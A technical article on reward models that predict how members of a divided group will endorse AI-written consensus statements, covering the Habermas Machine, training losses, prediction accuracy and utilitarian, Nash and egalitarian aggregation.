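# Reward models that predict who will endorse a group statement

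## What endorsement-predicting systems do and where they came from

An endorsement-predicting system writes a statement on behalf of a group whose members disagree. It drafts several versions, predicts how much each member would agree with each one, combines the predictions using a rule, and puts forward the version that scores best. Researchers have tried such systems on political questions, first in small online groups and later in a virtual citizens' assembly. Developers of AI models have begun to ask whether similar systems could help decide how their models should behave.

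Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues at DeepMind built an early endorsement-predicting system, described in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022). In one example from the paper, participants considered whether to lower the speed limit on roads. One was content with the higher limits but wanted some of the lower ones, such as 30 miles per hour in built-up areas, reduced further and better enforced. Another supported lower limits because fast driving pollutes, wastes fuel, wears rubber particles off tyres and kills people, without shortening journeys much. A third thought the limits were mostly fine and liked the reduced ones already in place around local schools and parks.

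The system used these three opinions to write, in the group's voice, that current limits are appropriate, that the authorities should enforce them more strictly where there are many pedestrians, such as near schools, and that people need more education about how fast driving affects fuel efficiency and pollution. The participant who wanted lower limits did not get them, but their reasons were included as a topic for public education. The first participant's request for lower limits in towns was reduced to a call for better enforcement. Bakker and colleagues drew this example at random from cases with three opinions and a question that divided the group, so it gives a fair idea of the system's ordinary output in 2022.

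The opinions went first to the *generator*, a language model. This is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next word, and it writes by repeatedly predicting a word and adding it to the text. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) describe a model at this stage as "a next-word prediction machine". It can continue almost any text but has no special aptitude for speaking on behalf of a group, so developers *fine-tune* it by training it further on a smaller set of examples of the writing they want. Bakker and colleagues fine-tuned Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion adjustable parameters, on statements that earlier participants had rated as high in quality. They did not filter these examples by agreement, because they wanted the generator to keep producing a range of stances for selection in the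 later steps.

The system used a language model to generate 16 candidate statements from the same prompt. The candidates differed because a language model picks its words partly at random. A separate model then took one candidate and one participant's opinion at a time and predicted, as a score, how much that participant would agree with the candidate. The system averaged the three participants' scores for each candidate and returned the candidate with the highest average as the group statement.

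Drawing N candidates and keeping the top scorer is known as *best-of-N selection*, or reranking. It leaves the generator unchanged, whereas the usual alternative, reinforcement learning, adjusts the generator to make high-scoring text more likely. Bakker and colleagues preferred reranking partly because it let them change, after training, how the scores were combined. Researchers later tested the Habermas Machine, a subsequent system, by removing parts of it. Tessler and colleagues report that predicting and combining the scores accounted for most of the endorsement its statements won.

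### One score for everyone, or one for each person

The model that supplied the 48 numbers is a variant of a standard tool. A *reward model*, in the textbook definition of *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. To train one, developers show people pairs of responses, ask which is better, and adjust the model until the preferred responses tend to get the higher numbers. They often assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that a rater prefers response $a$ to response $b$ depends only on the gap between their scores:

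$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,a) - r(x,b))}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $r$ is the reward model. The score $r(x, a)$ does not depend on who is judging. If 60 percent of the judgments favor $a$ over $b$, the best fit scores $a$ about 0.4 higher than $b$. The gap is the same whether every rater leans slightly towards $a$ or 60 percent of them insist on $a$ and the rest insist on $b$. This may do little harm for a summary of a news article, which can be checked against facts. On speed limits, however, raters are commonly split into opposing groups, and a single score does not show that split.

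Reward models erase some groups' opinions more than others'. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared the opinions implicit in reward models with those of different demographic groups and found a poor match for several of them. Prompting the models to take a particular group's side was not enough to correct the mismatch.

A *personalized reward model* has one more input, which in the system of Bakker and colleagues is a person's written opinion. The model computes $r(x, o_i, y)$, where $x$ is the question, $o_i$ is the opinion that person $i$ wrote, and $y$ is the candidate statement. A single network, trained on participants' own ratings, is used for everyone, and changing the opinion changes the score for the same statement. The personalization is limited because the model has only a short paragraph from each person. Still, the reward model takes the opinions one at a time, while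 the generator takes them all together, so the system can predict that a statement will please two people and annoy a third.

### Adding up scores, or counting votes

A formula called a *social welfare function* then combines the predicted individual scores for a statement into one score for the group. The simplest one takes the average. Another takes the lowest individual score, so it favors the statement whose lowest score is highest. Any such formula requires a given score to mean the same thing for every person, which Bakker and colleagues say they assumed "for simplicity".

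Averaging people's scores relies on the large assumption that a point means the same amount for everyone. Suppose two people prefer statement A to statement B by one point each, while a third prefers B by three points. B has the higher average. That is the right choice if the third person really cares three times as much, but a mistake if they merely use bigger numbers, and we can't tell which from the scores. A *voting rule* avoids this problem by using only each person's ranking of the candidates, so A wins by two to one. But if the third person does care three times as much, the result doesn't reflect that.

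DeepMind's researchers moved from comparing the strength of different people's preferences to counting rankings. Tessler and colleagues call such comparisons questionable and add that they may reward participants who exaggerate. The Habermas Machine therefore turns its predicted scores into rankings and counts them as in an election. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) object in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* that its counting rule lets even a slight majority override everyone else.

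### From collected votes to predicted ones

The idea of searching for statements that a divided public can agree on is older than language models. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, trace it through a series of online platforms. Their history is easier to follow with a table in mind, where each row is a person, each column is a statement, and each cell holds that person's view of that statement. The systems differ mainly in who writes the statements and how the cells get filled.

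On Polis, which Colin Megill launched in 2014, participants submit short opinions and vote to agree, disagree or pass on one another's. Taiwan used it to gather public views on the regulation of Uber. Polis's software groups people who vote alike and looks for statements that win approval in every group. Most people vote on only a few statements, so most of the table of participants' votes is empty.

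Remesh, a similar platform that the United Nations has used in peacebuilding, statistically infers the votes that participants did not cast. In *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023) used it to collect around 5,000 written responses and nearly 100,000 votes, from which they estimated how every participant would have voted on every response. Revel and Pénigaud cite a reported accuracy of 75 to 80 percent for Remesh's inference. Predicted endorsement was therefore in use before anyone combined it with a text generator. Researchers working on "virtual democracy" had separately trained models on stakeholders' past choices so that the predicted preferences could be used to allocate donated food or match kidney donors. In all of these cases, the predictions only helped to choose among options that came from another source.

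Bakker and colleagues changed both parts of the table in 2022. Models write the statements in the columns and fill the cells by predicting each person's endorsement from a paragraph of their opinion. Because nobody has voted on these statements, this is a much bolder inference than filling gaps between votes. Unlike on Remesh, where a wrong guess sits among many real votes on the same response, a wrong guess here has no real votes alongside it until people see the finished statement.

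*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) developed a theory of the idea. Social choice is the mathematical study of voting, which normally starts from a fixed list of options. The Brexit referendum offered two, so an intermediate arrangement could not win even if more people would have backed it. Fish and colleagues proposed that a language model could supply the missing options and predict what people would think of them. They separated these jobs into a *generative query* for a new statement that suits a given set of people and a *discriminative query* for how much a given person values a given statement. This lets researchers prove what a procedure guarantees if the answers are perfect, and test separately how good the answers are. Instead of a single text, their procedure returns a *slate*, a few statements that together represent the population. They credit Bakker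 and colleagues as an inspiration.

The best-known system in the family, the Habermas Machine, came a year later. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) reported experiments on it with 5,734 participants. The system is named after the theorist Jürgen Habermas, who held that people reach mutual understanding through communication. It keeps the generator and the personalized reward model but replaces the average with a simulated election. As Chooi and colleagues describe it, each election picks one winner from 16 candidates. The system repeats this until it has four winners, which the real members of the group then rank. The members then write criticisms of the winning statement, and the whole process runs again on the criticisms. Using prediction to filter candidates before a human vote limits the damage a bad prediction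 can do, but the vote cannot bring back a good candidate that the filter discarded.

Since then, some researchers have used the predictions at a different stage. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) describes a method that searches as it writes the text, instead of choosing among finished drafts. The method needs no separate reward model. It measures a person's dissatisfaction by how improbable the text is under a language model instructed to express that person's opinion, and it tries to improve the result for the most dissatisfied person. In *Probably Approximately Consensus*, Blair, Armstrong and colleagues (2026) look for a whole region of opinion with broad agreement, which they model as an interval on a line, and prove how well an algorithm can learn it from data.

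*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website of the same name where each user has an AI agent that interviews them and keeps notes. The agent can later join a debate on its own, write an opinion in the user's name, propose a statement and rank the others. In every earlier system the opinion came from the person, but here the agent predicts it. Opinions that agents wrote unprompted resembled one another more than opinions that followed an interview on the topic, and in one debate 36 of 54 began with the same words. This may mean that agents lose some of what distinguishes their users' views, but only 33 opinions came from such interviews, and similar wording does not prove that an agent got its user wrong.

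In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) had agents argue on people's behalf over how to divide a budget among AI safety priorities. The 746 people who tried it preferred this to giving their views to a single AI model that wrote the policy alone, but most would rather have taken part themselves.

### Why AI developers took an interest

A company that trains a chatbot has to decide how the chatbot should behave when users disagree about that. Some companies write their decisions down, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec, which it calls a "formal framework for model behavior". For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide, compared their views with the Model Spec and changed parts of it where the two differed. Two years earlier, the company had paid ten teams to design ways for the public to take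 part in such decisions. *Bringing AI participation down to scale* (Moats and Ganguly, 2025) reviews that program critically. The process that Konya and colleagues ran on Remesh had the same purpose and produced guidelines for how AI assistants should handle medical advice, vaccine information and wars. Between 75 and 81 percent of the Americans surveyed supported the guidelines.

Statements that a divided public endorses can also be used directly in training. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, asked 1,002 American adults to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. From 1,127 submissions they took those with the highest approval across opinion groups, edited them into a "constitution", a written list of principles, and fine-tuned a language model to follow it. This model showed less bias on nine social dimensions than one trained on the developer's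 own principles, and did equally well on tests of language and mathematics. Huang and colleagues also mention, but did not pursue, the option of keeping every statement and weighting it by its approval score during reinforcement learning.

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposes training language models to write Community Notes, which users of X attach to misleading posts. The models would learn from the ratings of people with different viewpoints to write notes that such people find helpful. This training needs far more judgments than a panel of volunteers can supply, which is the practical argument for using a model to predict them.

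Revel and Pénigaud see promise in these tools for helping a public understand itself, but warn against using their output for binding decisions. They would treat a generated statement as a guide that people can dispute. Training a model on such a statement goes further, because the people who later use the model get the resulting behavior whether or not they would have endorsed the statement.

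## Predicting whether one person will endorse a statement

Bakker and colleagues trained a reward model that scores one candidate statement for one participant, given the question and that participant's written opinion. It starts from the same Chinchilla model as the generator. A language model converts its input into a long list of numbers before it predicts the next word, and the reward model has an extra layer that turns this list into a single score instead of predicting a word.

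The reward model takes only one person's opinion as input because it predicts that person's reaction, whereas the generator needs everyone's opinions in order to combine them. Each person rated statements with the question and their own opinion on screen as a reminder, so the model's input matches what the rater saw but leaves out whatever else they knew about their own views. Taking one opinion at a time also lets the same model work for groups of three or five.

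### How ratings became training data

In each session, participants worked through four questions. They had five minutes per question to write between 10 and 200 words, and they could not paste text. They then rated their agreement with six candidate statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

The generator had written two of the six statements from three opinions, two from four and two from five, so in a group of five it silently left out as many as two people. Bakker and colleagues did this to get data for groups of different sizes. It also gave the reward model examples of how people react to statements written without their opinions. In later evaluation sessions, people whose opinions the generator had not received agreed with its statements about half a point less than the others did, although they rated the writing about as highly. So a short opinion carries some information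 about what its author will endorse.

Six ratings make 15 possible pairs of statements. For each pair, Bakker and colleagues recorded only which statement was rated higher, and they dropped pairs whose ratings were equal or one point apart. Someone who gave ratings of 7, 6, 5, 5, 3 and 2 would contribute ten pairs. A one-point difference is probably often noise, and dropping those pairs as well as the ties made training faster and the predictions better, even on test pairs that were one point apart.

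Bakker and colleagues also removed inconsistent raters. Everyone rated each statement twice, in a new order the second time, and they measured how well the two sets of ratings matched using a version of Cohen's kappa that penalizes large discrepancies more than small ones. Kappa is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a match no better than chance. They kept the 1,028 of 1,524 participants who scored at least 0.6, because they thought inconsistent raters were probably not paying attention. Some of the people they removed may instead have been torn, or may have found the statements hard to read. If so, the model learned mostly from people with settled views who read easily.

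Two rounds of data collection produced 10,434 training pairs, about ten for each participant they kept.

### The loss function

Training adjusts the model to reduce a *loss*, a number that measures how badly its predictions fit the data. Bakker and colleagues used the standard cross-entropy loss for pairs:

$$L = -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,\,o_i,\,y^+,\,y^-)\in D}\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,o_i,y^+)-r(x,o_i,y^-))}}$$

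$D$ is the set of training pairs, $y^+$ is the statement person $i$ preferred, and $y^-$ is the other. As before, $x$ is the question and $o_i$ is the person's opinion. The fraction is the Bradley-Terry probability that the person prefers $y^+$, now with their opinion as an input. If the model scores the preferred statement one point higher than the other, that probability is 73 percent and the pair adds 0.31 to the sum. If it scores the preferred statement one point lower, the probability is 27 percent and the pair adds 1.31. Training therefore raises the preferred statement's score relative to the other's.

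The formula contains only differences between two scores for the same person. Adding 10 to all of one person's scores would leave the loss unchanged, so training doesn't ensure that a score of 2 means the same level of agreement for everyone. Such a shift is harmless if the system averages the scores, because it raises every statement's average equally, but it can change which member the system identifies as least satisfied. Pairs also discard the strength of a preference. Rating two statements 7 and 1 produces the same label as rating them 5 and 3.

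Bakker and colleagues stopped training before the model had gone through all the pairs once because it was already beginning to overfit, or learn quirks of the training data. Many pairs share a statement, so most statements had appeared several times by then. They tested the model on new questions by counting how often it picked the statement a participant had preferred. It beat simple rules such as choosing the longer statement or the one that shared the most words with the participant's opinion, so it had learned more than that people like statements that repeat their own words. They chart the accuracies but give no overall figure in the text. The second round of data raised accuracy by only about one percentage point, and since data collection was expensive, they did not collect more.

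### A smaller model trained on rankings

Tessler and colleagues trained the Habermas Machine's reward model on rankings. Participants ranked four statements at a time, according to *Habermas Machine*, a LessWrong post that summarizes the experiments and their supplementary material. Each ranking yields six pairs of statements, and the researchers fitted the Bradley-Terry model to these pairs as before. The reward model has 1.4 billion parameters, compared with the generator's 70 billion.

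A small model is convenient because the system must make many predictions while the participants wait. Choosing one winner from 16 candidates for five people takes 80 predictions, and showing the group four winners takes 320. Earlier results suggested that a small model would be good enough. When Bakker and colleagues used 1.4-billion-parameter models for both writing and scoring, groups preferred the full-size system's statements in only 59 percent of comparisons. About three-quarters of the time, the small system beat 70-billion-parameter models that had instructions but no fine-tuning.

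The researchers also tested whether they needed to train a reward model. They gave the question and a person's opinion to Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger general-purpose model from Google, and used it to predict that person's ranking in two ways. First, they calculated the probability Gemini assigned to each statement as a continuation of the prompt. The LessWrong post calls this a "pretty strange method" and says its failure is unsurprising. Second, they asked Gemini for a ranking. Both methods did better than chance but significantly worse than the small trained model. The post does not give the accuracy of either model.

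In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler and colleagues attribute the small model's success to its training on human preferences for this task. That is plausible, but Gemini 1.5 Pro dates from 2024 and is far behind current models, so the comparison doesn't show whether training a reward model is still worth the effort.

### How well newer models predict individuals

A trained model also outperformed prompted ones in a similar comparison with models from 2025. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) describes a small model, based on a text-reading network called DeBERTa, that predicts how people will rate summaries of a public deliberation. Its predictions correlated better with human ratings than those of GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, even when the larger models were given five worked examples. The ratings were still hard to predict, and a larger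 DeBERTa model trained on the same data reached correlations of only about 0.12 to 0.22.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, also tested prompted models, but gave them far more information about each person. They built each "digital twin" by giving a language model one person's answers (about 128,000 characters) to over 500 questions on demographics, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. The same people then took part in 19 new studies, and Peng and colleagues compared each person's answers with the twin's on 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a particular article.

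| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Accuracy here is one minus the average error as a share of the scale's range, so an error of one point on a seven-point scale scores 0.833. The 500 answers barely improved accuracy. The correlation measures whether people who gave higher answers than others also had twins who gave higher answers. Correlation matters more for a personalized reward model, which has to distinguish between the members of a group. A model that predicts which statements are generally popular can rank them fairly well for most people and still fail to identify the one person who objects.

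Peng and colleagues also discuss a more encouraging study, which built twins from two-hour interviews with over 1,000 people. Those twins matched people's survey answers 85 percent as well as the people matched their own answers when they retook the survey. Peng and colleagues point out that the data are not public, and that nobody outside the study can check how much the interviews overlapped with the survey questions.

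None of this measures the Habermas Machine's reward model directly. The twins had a lot of information about each person but often none about their views on the question being asked, whereas a Habermas Machine participant writes a paragraph on that exact question. That paragraph may be more useful for prediction than many answers about personality.

### What a paragraph leaves out

A paragraph of opinion is still limited evidence of what a person will endorse. Opinions in the Habermas Machine experiments averaged 65 words, and a group statement may raise points that a participant never mentioned. In the speed limit example, the group statement called for educating people about fuel efficiency and pollution. Two of the three participants had written nothing about either, so the model had to predict their reactions with no direct evidence.

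Another example from Bakker and colleagues shows how such a guess can go wrong. The question was whether to ban smoking in the home. One participant wrote that the government had no place imposing such a ban. Another also opposed it, citing privacy, but thought smoking should be banned around children. One candidate statement proposed a ban in homes with children. The first participant agreed with it and the second was neutral, although their paragraphs suggested that the second would be more likely to agree. Perhaps the first participant had not thought about children before reading the statement.

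Predictions seem to improve when the model sees more of what a person wrote. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* tested this with 42 people who had written their opinions on abortion and rated five statements. Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, was used to calculate how probable each statement was as a paraphrase of a person's opinion. These probabilities correlated better with the person's ratings when the prompt contained more of the opinion, but the correlation was still "somewhat low" with the full text. A stronger model might have done better with the same text, so this is weak evidence about how well a person's written opinion can predict their ratings.

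Some systems, such as Community Notes, can learn about a person over time by using their past ratings. Bakker and colleagues recruited new participants for every session, so their reward model had no data on them from earlier sessions. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) identifies poor performance for new users who have given little feedback as a persistent weakness of personalized reward models.

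### Unequal accuracy

A reward model may make more errors for some people than for others. Tessler and colleagues (2026) argue that a fair system must predict everyone's preferences equally well, and they compare a system that doesn't to a confusing ballot that some voters struggle to fill in. They are concerned about people from underrepresented groups, people who find it hard to put their views into words, and people who write most naturally in non-standard English or another language.

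A simple calculation shows what is at stake. Suppose the system compares two statements by counting predicted votes, and it predicts a certain person's vote correctly with probability $p$. That person's predicted vote then supports the right side with probability $p$ and the wrong side with probability $1-p$, so on average it is worth

$$p-(1-p)=2p-1$$

of a real vote. At 90 percent accuracy this is 0.8, and at 60 percent it is 0.2. The better-predicted person has four times the influence, even though the counting rule treats the two identically. Below 50 percent, a person's predicted vote does their own side harm.

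People with rare views could end up in that position. A model trained mostly on common opinions learns what a typical supporter of lower speed limits likes to read. Someone who supports lower limits only because they ride horses on country lanes may get the same scores as a typical supporter, including a high score for a statement about pollution that doesn't interest them. The distortions Peng and colleagues found in digital twins include stereotyping and uneven representation of different groups.

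The data behind the Habermas Machine came from 2,110 people recruited online in the UK, and people over 65 were underrepresented. The system performed as well with a demographically representative sample as with the usual online participants. But wrong predictions about a small group would hardly affect its average performance, and Tessler and colleagues call for tests on specific subgroups.

Collecting more ratings from the same people is unlikely to solve this. *Capturing Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) derives a bound on the error of a reward model that adapts to individual users. The bound depends on both the number of examples and the number of people who gave feedback.

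### Simulated groups that agree too much

If a model pulls everyone's predicted answers toward the typical one, the group will look more united than it is. The digital twins' answers varied less from person to person than the real answers. A system that predicts endorsement and has this fault could pick a statement that it wrongly predicts everyone will accept. Picking statements by score can make the error worse, because it favors statements whose scores happen to be too high.

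Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, looked for excess agreement in simulated discussions. The study used recordings of real online groups working on the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle in which players see four cards and decide which to turn over to test a rule about letters and numbers. The right answer is the vowels and the odd numbers. For each of 100 human groups, Shao created a group of AI agents, one per participant, and gave each agent the answer its participant had chosen before the discussion. The agents then discussed the puzzle. Shao ran them on a DeepSeek model in both its ordinary chat mode and its reasoning mode.

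The fairest comparison is limited to the 45 groups in which every human took part in the discussion. All members ended with the same answer in 51.1 percent of these human groups, 85.2 percent of their simulated counterparts in chat mode, and 95.6 percent in reasoning mode. Across all 100 groups the human figure was only 24 percent, partly because a fifth of participants never posted a message but their last recorded answers still counted. Shao chose the narrower comparison after seeing the results, which would normally be a reason for caution, but a separate comparison of submitted answers from 98 groups found almost the same gaps between human and simulated groups, at 34 and 44 percentage points.

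The agents' agreement was also weak evidence that they were right. When Shao replaced the letters and numbers with ordinary words, so that the agents could not recall the famous answer, groups in reasoning mode agreed 98.7 percent of the time, and 74 percent of all groups agreed on a wrong answer.

These results apply most directly to systems like Habermolt, where agents debate on people's behalf. They apply less directly to the Habermas Machine, whose reward model scores each person separately, without simulating a discussion. In chat mode, most of the agreement came from discussion. When Shao hid the agents' messages from one another, full agreement in that mode fell from 87 to 31 percent. In reasoning mode it remained at 91 percent, because the agents solved the familiar puzzle on their own. Political questions have no such solution. In an additional study of 20 people discussing the ethics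 of AI in hiring, the simulated groups converged less than the real ones. Five groups are too few to establish a pattern, but the reversal suggests that developers can't correct predicted agreement by subtracting a standard amount.

### Using uncertainty and asking people

Tessler and colleagues (2026) suggest several ways to limit the damage from wrong predictions. One is to replace the single best guess about each person with a range of possible reactions and their probabilities. Suppose the model gives a 60 percent chance that someone would rate statement A at 6 and a 40 percent chance that they would rate it at 1, and is confident that they would rate statement B at 5. A system that compared best guesses would choose A, with a 6 against B's 5. If it compared expected ratings instead, it would choose B, because A's expected rating is only $0.6\times 6+0.4\times 1=4$, and so avoid a statement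 that the person might strongly reject. Tessler and colleagues also mention "robust aggregation", which uses counting methods whose results a few bad predictions can't easily change.

They acknowledge that neither method removes bias from the reward model itself. Accounting for uncertainty can even reduce the influence of the people whose preferences the model is most uncertain about. If the model predicts much the same rating from someone for every statement, that person will have almost no effect on which statement has the highest average.

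A better option, suggested by Tessler and colleagues, is for the system to ask a person clarifying questions when its predictions about them are especially uncertain. In the smoking example, it could have asked the first participant whether children made a difference. The questions would need to be about points on which the candidate statements differ, because hundreds of answers on other subjects helped the digital twins so little. Answering more questions would also take participants' time and may be hard for people who struggle to write about their views.

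The last suggestion is to show people the model's predictions about them during the deliberation and let them make corrections. This could help people whose views the model predicts poorly from their writing, because correcting a predicted vote is easier than explaining an opinion in the kind of prose the model handles well. But reading all 16 candidates to correct a predicted ranking is nearly as much work as ranking them oneself, and in a large group most people would probably check only a few. The system could ask each person about the predictions that are most uncertain and most likely to change the result. People could also enter false corrections to get the result they want, just as they could write a misleading opinion.

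## Utilitarian, egalitarian and Nash welfare over predicted approval

Once a system has predicted every member's score for every candidate statement, it has to decide how much one person's objection should count against another person's approval. Bakker and colleagues made this adjustable. They combined the predicted scores with the *isoelastic* family of social welfare functions, in which a single number, $\alpha$, sets the degree of inequality aversion, or how heavily low scores count:

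$$W_\alpha(u_1,\dots,u_n)=\begin{cases}\left(\dfrac{1}{n}\displaystyle\sum_{i=1}^{n}u_i^{\,1-\alpha}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}} & \alpha\ge 0,\ \alpha\neq 1\\[2ex] \left(\displaystyle\prod_{i=1}^{n}u_i\right)^{\frac{1}{n}} & \alpha=1\end{cases}$$

Here $u_i$ is person $i$'s score and $n$ is the size of the group. Bakker and colleagues justify the choice with a result from the economist Hervé Moulin, that any social welfare function meeting six desirable conditions has this form. (Some authors use the term differently. In the textbook chapter *Aggregation*, a social welfare function turns individual rankings, rather than scores, into a ranking for the group.)

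Setting $\alpha=0$ makes both exponents 1 and leaves the ordinary mean, which is utilitarian welfare. At $\alpha=1$ the exponent $1/(1-\alpha)$ is undefined, so the formula needs a limit. Write $p=1-\alpha$. When $p$ is close to zero, $u^p\approx 1+p\ln u$, and therefore

$$W_\alpha\approx\left(1+\frac{p}{n}\sum_i\ln u_i\right)^{1/p}\longrightarrow\ \exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\ln u_i\right)=\left(\prod_i u_i\right)^{1/n}$$

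Nash welfare, named after the mathematician John Nash, is the geometric mean of a statement's predicted approval scores. Ranking statements by this mean gives the same order as ranking them by the product of their scores.

As $\alpha$ grows, $1-\alpha$ becomes a large negative number, so low scores dominate the sum. At $\alpha=11$, a score of 2 contributes about 276,000 times as much as a score of 7. In the limit, $W_\alpha$ equals the lowest score. This is egalitarian welfare, which Bakker and colleagues also call Rawlsian, after the philosopher John Rawls, who argued for choosing whatever is best for the worst-off.

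The parameter also sets how much a small gain for each person counts, with a weight proportional to $u^{-\alpha}$ for someone with score $u$. A small gain for a person at 2 counts the same as an equal gain for a person at 7 when $\alpha=0$, 3.5 times as much when $\alpha=1$, and about 12 times as much when $\alpha=2$. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) uses the same family with $1-\alpha$ as the parameter, so the mean is at 1, Nash welfare at 0 and the minimum at minus infinity.

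### Five people and three statements

A group has a majority of three and a minority of two, and all five members rate statements on the same seven-point scale of agreement. We assume for now that the system predicts their ratings perfectly.

| Statement | Each majority member | Each minority member | Mean | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 2 | **5.0** | 1372 | 2 |
| B | 6 | 3 | 4.8 | **1944** | 3 |
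| C | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 1024 | **4** |

A wins under the mean, B under the product (Nash welfare) and C under the minimum. Replacing A with B costs each of the three majority members one point and gives each of the two minority members one point, so the mean falls. Nash welfare rises by 42 percent because it depends on proportional changes, and the majority members each lose a seventh of their score while the minority members each gain half of theirs. Only the minority's gain affects the minimum. A wins for $\alpha$ up to about 0.42, B from there to about 3.2, and C above that.

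Maximizing the mean maximizes the group's total predicted approval, but Zhong and colleagues point out that a high average can coexist with a very low value for someone. Statement A is an example, since two of the five members disagree with it.

The minimum protects whoever would be least satisfied. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* defends it for single statements because a consensus should be agreeable to everyone. But a rating of 4 means "neutral", so choosing C replaces a statement that three people strongly support with one that nobody supports. The minimum also ignores every score except the lowest, so a statement that scores 4 with all five members would beat one that scores 7 with four of them and 3.9 with the fifth.

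Nash welfare is a compromise that favors even approval. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, illustrate this with two responses, one worth 2 to everybody and the other worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The means are equal, but for one person from each half, the product is 4 for the first response and 3 for the second. When a system can choose a lottery over statements, maximizing Nash welfare also protects coalitions in proportion to their size. A minority gets much less protection when the system must choose a single statement. B wins in the example even though both minority members still somewhat disagree with it.

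A system can calculate any of the three functions only if it keeps each person's scores separate. Zhong and colleagues give an example in which half the population values three options at 1, ½ and 0, and the other half values them at 0, ½ and 1. If a developer pools everyone's comparisons, every pair of options is tied, so training on them gives a reward model no basis for ranking the middle option above the others. With separate scores, both Nash and egalitarian welfare select the middle option, because it is the only one that both halves value above 0.

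### Scores with no fixed zero

The training data don't fully determine any of the scores, so keeping the scores separate doesn't make them comparable. The derivation below is my own.

Build a second reward model from the trained one by adding a number that may depend on the question and the person's opinion but not on the statement:

$$r'(x,o_i,y)=r(x,o_i,y)+c_i$$

Training compares only scores for the same person, so $c_i$ cancels. The two models therefore fit the data equally well, and more data of the same kind could never tell them apart. The constants shift every statement's mean by the same amount, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i c_i$, so the same statement wins. The minimum and the product offer no such protection. The constants can change which person has the lowest score, and they change the ratios on which the product depends. If the model's scores for both minority members happen to be three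 points higher, the example becomes:

| Statement | Each majority member | Each minority member | Mean | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 5 | **6.2** | **8575** | 5 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 7776 | **6** |
| C | 4 | 7 | 5.2 | 3136 | 4 |

Nash welfare now selects A instead of B, and egalitarian welfare selects B instead of C, even though nobody's predicted preferences have changed. The minority members still prefer C to B and B to A by one point each.

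Adding larger constants to people's scores can defeat the purpose of taking the minimum. If each minority member's scores rise by six points, A wins under the minimum too, because the minority never has the lowest score. If instead only one majority member's scores fall by six points, that person has the lowest score for every statement, so their scores alone determine the outcome. An egalitarian rule over such scores protects whoever the model scores lowest, who may not be the least satisfied person.

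The constants probably don't vary this much. The same network scores everyone and is trained only briefly, which limits how far its outputs can drift. But training doesn't push the constants towards the right values, and they could depend on irrelevant features of a person's opinion. If short opinions tended to get low scores, people who write little would receive extra protection.

Zhong and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem. They add the same constant to every party's reward to keep all values positive, and note that although it cancels from every comparison, a different constant may lead to a different choice. Because the constant is the same for everyone, it cannot change which statement has the highest minimum, but it can change which has the highest product. Adding 6 to all fifteen scores in the original example gives A a product of 140,608 and B a product of 139,968,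 so A wins.

Nash welfare also needs positive scores. If the researchers had numbered the seven ratings from −3 to 3, A would score 3 with the majority and −2 with the minority. A's product would be 108 and B's would be 8, so A would win because the minority's two negative scores multiply to a positive number. Scores from a Bradley-Terry model can easily be negative, and Bakker and colleagues don't mention converting them to positive numbers. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* avoids this problem by calculating Nash welfare from probabilities, which can't be negative.

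Few reasonable rules besides the mean are unaffected by these constants. A theorem in *Social Choice with Changing Preferences* (2020) covers rules that treat people alike, respect unanimous preferences and compare two options using only people's scores for those two. If such a rule also gives the same result whatever constant each person's scores contain, it must agree with the utilitarian rule.

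A developer who wants to use the minimum or the product can fix the constants by training the model to predict the ratings themselves, instead of which of two statements a person rated higher. The model would then have to learn that one person's ratings are generally around 6 and another's around 3. Alternatively, the system could subtract each person's score for a common reference statement from their score for each candidate, which cancels $c_i$. The choice of reference would then matter, because people who already like it have little to gain and would look badly off under every candidate.

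More comparisons can help only if the model sets the zero point of each person's scale without relying on comparisons. Halpern and colleagues report that one comparison per person cannot distinguish a population that is indifferent between two responses from one split evenly between strong opposing preferences. They also describe results showing that two comparisons per person are enough to optimize any welfare function. Those results use models similar to one that scores a response as a weighted sum of its features with no free constant, which fixes each person's zero in advance.

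### An experiment that found no difference

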